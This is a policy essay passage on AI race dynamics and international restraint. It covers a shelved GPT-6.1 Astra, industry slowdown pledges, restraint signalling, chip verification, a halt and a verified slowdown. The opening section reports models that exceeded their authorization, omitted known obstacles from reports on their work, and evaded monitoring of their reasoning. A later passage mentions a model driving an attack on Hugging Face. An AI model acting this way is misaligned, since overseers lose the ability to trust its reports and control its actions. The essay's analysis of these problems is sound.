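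### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

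GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time, advertising it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for helping to improve AI.

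OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, then released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra before it had fully solved a related problem with honest reporting. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on these omissions, and the company said it was investigating the cause. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company never released that model to the public.

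### Calls to slow down together

After these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said the industry should pace its development. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, they would then coordinate their pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also called for a joint slowdown.

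Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not others followed. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Neither promised to slow down alone. This fits Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which treats the shared level of risk as outside any one company's control.

Three days later, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns without any agreement. A company can delay a model by itself, as OpenAI also did, but it is less clear whether it would still do so if the delay lasted a year and its competitors carried on.

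On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also promised never to "stifle" AI. The accord's measures could expose a careless company, but they don't set a common pace for AI development, so most of the pressure to race remains.

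Critics would say that any agreement on speed protects incumbents. Companies at the frontier already have customers, chips and strong models, so a common speed limit could preserve their ranking. It could also raise their profits, as a common rule on speed does for the labs in Gan's analysis. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from raising profits by agreeing to hold back. Costly safety requirements could further harm smaller firms, which have less revenue to pay for auditors and secure data centres.

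The charge that incumbents would profit from a slower pace is strongest against rules that apply to every developer regardless of what it builds. A limit that binds only the most capable models would instead help smaller companies, which could keep advancing until they reached it. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, although the company would still benefit if a rule slowed its closest rivals. Incumbents' stake in a slowdown is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it does not reduce the danger.

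### Whether any company relinquished a capability

All these cases fall well short of giving up capability. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and later resumed it. They withheld Mythos, Astra's advanced cyber skills and GPT-6.1 Astra from most or all customers, but shared the first two in a limited way by giving selected organisations access. The Charter clause could require more, because OpenAI would have to stop competing with another project and start helping it, but OpenAI has not applied the clause.

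The case closest to giving up capability involves the unnamed research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had "deactivated" the model, while OpenAI said it had "quarantined" the weights, which means it could use them again. Even if OpenAI had deleted the weights, it would have kept the researchers, chips and training methods that produced them. It would also have lost little of its position, because it was about to release Astra, which it described as more capable than the public model involved in the attack.

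Deleting the model might also have hurt safety, since researchers can learn from a model that has misbehaved. OpenAI expected other developers, including makers of open models, to reach similar capabilities soon, in which case deleting its own model would have removed the danger only briefly. But every developer with such a model could use the same argument to justify keeping it, until all developers had one.

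These cases also can't show how a lead affects a company's willingness to hold back, because other causes influenced all of them. The training pauses followed break-ins or signs that another might happen. A company whose software attacks other people's computers may face lawsuits and investigations, so it has reason to stop even if it doesn't care about the longer-term risks. California also has a law on catastrophic AI risks, SB 53.

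AI companies have commercial reasons both to hold models back and to release them. Businesses do not want an AI agent that exceeds its permissions and misleads them about its work, so OpenAI would have had reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even without any wider danger. The company was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and another break-in might have worried investors. But it also needed a strong new product, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

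The pauses were also short. Two weeks or 11 days would use up little of the three-to-six-month lead over China that Bessent estimated. Delays that short could matter more between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models were close, yet both companies stopped some work without a clear lead over the other. A developer may not need to be far ahead to accept a brief delay after a frightening incident. No company with a clear lead has yet paused for many months while a rival was catching up, without a recent accident or a law forcing it to stop. Such a pause would be a better test of whether a leader will give up capability.

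## How a leader could make restraint credible

A leader that will not give up a capability may still want to convince its rivals that it will not use the capability to destroy them. Rivals who doubt this may attack before the leader gets further ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals. The paper uses "restraint" narrowly, to mean that the country would keep its AI, and perhaps even gain a decisive strategic advantage, but would not threaten another state's survival. It calls breaking that limit "trampling".

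A leader gives up much less by restraining itself in this way than by relinquishing its capability. Patell and Guest recommend that leaders consider such restraint for their own sake, since even a war they won could be ruinous. At times during the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to win one.

### Why a rival may doubt the promise

A leader's growing power can make later penalties useless. A trade boycott that would badly damage its economy today might hardly matter once AI had made it many times richer. This power shift problem, as Patell and Guest call it, is a form of the commitment problem.

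The leader's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Voters may choose a more aggressive government, or the current one may become more ambitious once domination looks easy. A good record in ordinary politics is therefore limited evidence of how anyone would use a decisive strategic advantage.

Patell and Guest set out the problem as a game, illustrated here with invented numbers. A leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival can start a war to prevent this. Each side would lose 30 in a war. If there is no war and the leader tramples the rival, the rival loses 100, while an aggressive leader gains 50 and a restrained one gains nothing. If there is no war and the leader leaves the rival alone, both get 0. The rival does not know which kind of leader it faces.

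The rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 30 in a war, so it does better to hold off if it puts the chance of being trampled below 30 percent. Suppose it trusts the present leader completely but sees a 5 percent chance each year that an aggressive government will take over for good. After seven years, the cumulative chance is just over 30 percent. If the rival expects the leader's advantage to arrive then, it attacks, even though the present leader is sincere.

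### Four ways to pay for a promise

An aggressive leader can make a promise with nothing at stake as easily as a restrained one can, so states often try to show their intentions by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest classify these losses using the political scientist Kai Quek's scheme, based on when the loss occurs and whether the state's later conduct affects its size.

| Kind of cost | Possible example | When the leader pays |
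|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Later, and only if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on making AI obey limits | Now, whatever it does later |
| Instalment cost | Yearly spending on the same work | Later, whatever it does |
| Reducible cost | A deposit | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one by avoiding a war. In the example, suppose that paying a sunk cost persuades the rival not to attack. A restrained leader would pay up to 30, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive leader would pay up to 80, because it would also gain 50 by trampling. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The spending in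 the table would be an especially weak signal, because any leader wants its AI to follow instructions.

Tying hands can work because the leader incurs a penalty only if it tramples the rival. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 40, it makes the promise, breaks it and still comes out 10 ahead. If the penalty is 60, even an aggressive leader keeps the promise, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which kind of leader it faces.

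It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, particularly if the country seems to benefit. Other countries normally punish a state that breaks its promises by cooperating with it less, but a state that dominates them may not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being an admired leader to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

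A refundable deposit gives the leader a material reason to keep its word, and does not depend on voters or allies. It has to be worth at least as much as the leader could gain by trampling, which is 50 in the example. Even an aggressive leader would pay the deposit to avoid a war, and would then keep its promise in order to get the money back.

### How uncertainty helps

A rival certain of being trampled would need overwhelming reassurance, but few governments would be that certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose a rival puts the first two chances at 80 percent each and the third at 60 percent. Its overall chance of being trampled is then about 38 percent, which is enough for it to attack in the example. It would hold off if American measures reduced the chance of the United States using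 its advantage to 46 percent. If the rival were certain of the first two, that chance would have to fall below 30 percent.

Reassurance also doesn't have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years mainly needs to feel safe until then.

Patell and Guest suggest several steps the United States could begin now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of using force sparingly. Diplomats could repeat the country's promises and find out whether other governments believed them. Promises are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of restraint, but regular talks would also give a rival some warning if American aims were changing.

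Congress could also take more control over first strikes, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill, which never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. That definition would have excluded an attack by autonomous weapons that was over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can choose to tell just eight members of Congress about it.

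Some of these steps could alarm the rivals they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. Government promises may also leave a rival worried about American companies. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power.

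### Removing the option to attack

A leader could try to make itself unable to attack, instead of giving itself more to lose by attacking. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could build AI that lacks dangerous skills, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against another country, even when its own government orders it to.

A believable guarantee would remove both of the rival's worries, since it would not matter how powerful the leader became or who governed it. But nobody knows how to build one. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A model without military skills might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, and blocking all such research would give up much of what makes AI valuable.

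The guarantee would also have to cover later models. A system that refused to help with an attack could still help to build a successor that didn't refuse. In principle, each generation could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this would make mistakes hard to correct, because people need to be able to change an AI's goals when something goes wrong. A government could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

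### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three schemes that they consider speculative and far outside normal security policy.

Under an escrow arrangement, an independent third party would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it trampled a rival. If the deposit were money, the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips might work better. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it showed restraint. If it didn't, the host could seize or destroy them.

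The deposit of chips would have to grow with the leader's wealth. If the deposit was worth 10 percent of American output and output then grew tenfold, it would be worth only 1 percent. A leader with a decisive advantage might also take the deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that work only in defence. For example, a missile might fire only after its sensors had detected an attack. Many nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but those locks do not restrain the government that holds the codes.

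Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and the rival knew that the leader was not secretly building ordinary weapons. The shields would also have to be very hard to fool, because the leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler rule, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location.

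Under automatic degradation, sensors that detected an American first strike would cut the power to the United States' own military data centres or lock other important assets. A rival could then try to disarm the country by faking evidence of such a strike. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China disputed that the sanctions had legally returned. Unless a machine applies the penalty, even an automatic one needs other countries to carry it out.

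### What verification must show

All of these measures depend on what a rival can check. According to Patell and Guest, the rival would have to believe that the advanced AI systems it knows about obey the limits and that no others exist.

Tests can show how a known model behaves on a particular day. But anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, so the rival would also need evidence that nobody had changed the model since the test.

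Showing that no hidden system exists is harder. A single secret data centre would disprove the claim, but inspectors who find none may have missed one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges, along with the trade-off between openness and security.

Chips are the best available evidence, because frontier training takes thousands of them and only a few companies can design or make them. The table separates methods that inspectors could use today from those that still need development.

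| What the rival wants to know | Usable now | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether known models obey the limits | Tests by outside evaluators | Proof that nobody has altered a model since its test |
| What known data centres are doing | Inspectors on site | Devices that report the type of work without revealing secrets, and chips that enforce limits themselves |
| Whether hidden projects exist | Sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers | A nearly complete register of the world's AI chips |

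Writers disagree about how soon the proposed methods could be ready. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) expects monitoring devices for data centres to take one or two years. He contributed to the plan, which relies on these devices. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own assessment lists essential work as not started or not on track. Patell and Guest cite an estimate of several years for chips that enforce limits themselves. An agreement made soon would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors and intelligence agencies.

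### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could take the measures described so far alone, but in an agreement it could get something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. Under that treaty, the nuclear powers promised to help other countries with civilian nuclear energy if they agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty and American protection of allies are both likely reasons. But critics argue that the civilian help has also spread knowledge useful for weapons.

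In the AI version, the follower would agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and the leader would share other discoveries. For example, the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. The follower would save the cost of repeating that research and could avoid the leader's mistakes.

Stafford and Trager's main result is that sharing knowledge can keep a follower out of the race where paying money would fail. If the leader paid the follower every year, the leader would stop paying once the follower was too far behind to compete, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

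When the rewards for winning are high, the lead must also be neither too large nor too small. A follower far behind has no threat to bargain with, and one that is nearly level probably has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race.

The two sides do not need perfect monitoring, because a leader that hid a discovery from its rival would often have to keep it out of its products too, and so lose the income from it. But the follower's threat to resume racing protects it only while the race continues. If the leader builds something decisive, the follower has to rely on the leader's restraint, and the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe return.

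### A halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that everyone, including the leader, stop developing more capable AI until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

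The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about four times as many. Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the limit, so the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

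Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster could not exceed it quickly.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries through shared benefits or, if necessary, sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They accept that a halt would end the American lead, could expose secrets and would cost industry a great deal. They think a halt is worth these drawbacks because the alternative is a substantial risk of human extinction.

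### A verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slower race instead of a halt. In its "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, then stop for several years at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers work on safety.

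The leader would publish its methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Axios in *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he called this a serious concession to China because the United States would lose its lead in algorithms. In return, the United States would lock in part of its lead in chips.

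A lead in chips could become dangerous by itself, since chips would drive economic growth. Alexander compares an economy growing 150 percent a year with one growing 100 percent. If they start at the same size, the first is about nine times as large after ten years. The scenario therefore also limits growth and lets each country inspect the other's fastest-growing industrial zones.

Plan A includes something like Patell and Guest's escrow for both sides. New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, where each country's rival could destroy or seize them with less risk of a world war. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, it is meant to return both countries to roughly the computing power they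 had before the deal, so that they would not race even faster.

| | Technology sharing | Halt | Verified slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gives up | Sole use of some discoveries | Further progress, and in time its lead | Its secrets and its lead in algorithms |
| What it keeps | The right to develop the dangerous technology | Existing AI | Its model weights and a lead in chips |
| What it receives | A rival that stays out of the most dangerous research | A halt by everyone else | A slower rival and less risk of war |
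| How others detect cheating | Imperfect monitoring and a look at the leader's products | Chip tracking, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers | Published research and audited data centres |
| What happens after cheating | The follower resumes racing | Pressure, including sanctions | The other side can destroy new chips |

None of the three requires the leader to give up the models it already has. The halt comes closest to taking away the leader's advantage, because rivals could eventually reach the same limit.

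### Why an early deal costs less

A state that already leads compares any deal with what it could get by keeping its lead, but a state that doesn't yet know who will lead has to consider that it might lose. In the earlier example of a leader and a rival dividing everything at stake in AI, the leader rejects an equal split, which would give it 0.5 of the stakes, because it can expect 0.68 by keeping its lead. The rival can expect 0.17. If each side has an even chance of becoming the leader, each expects the average of the two, 0.425, and both would prefer a safe equal split.

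A state would accept that split if it put its own chance of leading below about 65 percent. But the two sides' estimates can add up to more than 100 percent, so if each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, both would refuse. Kokotajlo suspects something like this is happening now. He thinks China's leaders probably believe time is on their side, and that the American lead makes the United States more likely to think it can keep going.

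Signing an agreement early does not solve the commitment problem, because once one state is ahead, it can again expect 0.68 from breaking the agreement and only 0.50 from keeping it. But an early deal lets the two sides set up the penalties while neither is strong enough to ignore them. It is much easier to get a country to put its new data centres abroad before it has a decisive advantage than afterwards.

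Delay may also make verification harder. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread to more places and more factories may become able to make them. Alexander adds that if a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, a register of large data centres would not be enough. Smuggling already causes a related problem. Kokotajlo points out that if China doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it is keeping an agreement, even if it wants to.

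A leader could also take a first step without waiting for a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. Among other ideas, he tentatively suggests limiting developers to using 20 percent of their computing power for research and training. Some may now use about half. He guesses that the limit would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He argues that China would gain only a little on the United States because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

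### Secrecy and central control

Inspections of data centres could reveal too much, as Coe and Vaynman warned about arms control in general. Plan A avoids part of this problem by making the training methods public, but that helps everyone, including a secret project that wants to break the agreement, though such a project would still lack chips. The halt would protect the leader's secrets better in principle, but Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak them.

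Any body that can stop dangerous AI can also abuse its power. The halt's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have authority over what other countries may train and what scientists may study. Those two governments could use that authority to protect their own companies or keep everybody else behind. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some authoritarian risk but think the present course is riskier.

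Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the public could see what they were doing. This spreads power more widely than a single world regulator would, but it leaves many decisions open. A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how to monitor data centres and destroy chips but has no procedures for making decisions. For example, somebody would have to decide when to raise the capability ceiling and what to do if the two countries disagreed.

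### Enforcement and cheating

Bernard Baruch learned in 1946 that great powers resist punishments they cannot veto. Under Plan A, neither country would need the other's consent to punish it, but the punishment may be hard to use because it is so severe. A government would hesitate to destroy its rival's new chips over a small violation if it expected to lose its own in return. A rival could exploit this by cheating a little at a time. Kokotajlo argues that the deal would become more stable each year because both economies would have more to lose. Those growing stakes would also make the threat to end the deal less believable.

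Friedman objects more broadly that better monitoring cannot explain why either state would keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power changed. Alexander also expects the deal to be fragile, noting that the Iran agreement ran into trouble after barely two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

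A follower may have the strongest reason to cheat, because an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage in chips keeps the follower behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports that, by the project's calculation, a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion.

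Kokotajlo replies that if a secret project could succeed much sooner, the danger without an agreement would be even greater. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months. This is a good argument for having an agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would last. The hidden project would continue after the legal ones stopped at the ceiling, so a longer pause would give it more time to overtake them. Alexander therefore thinks the two countries would have to finish what they wanted to do within a decade or two.
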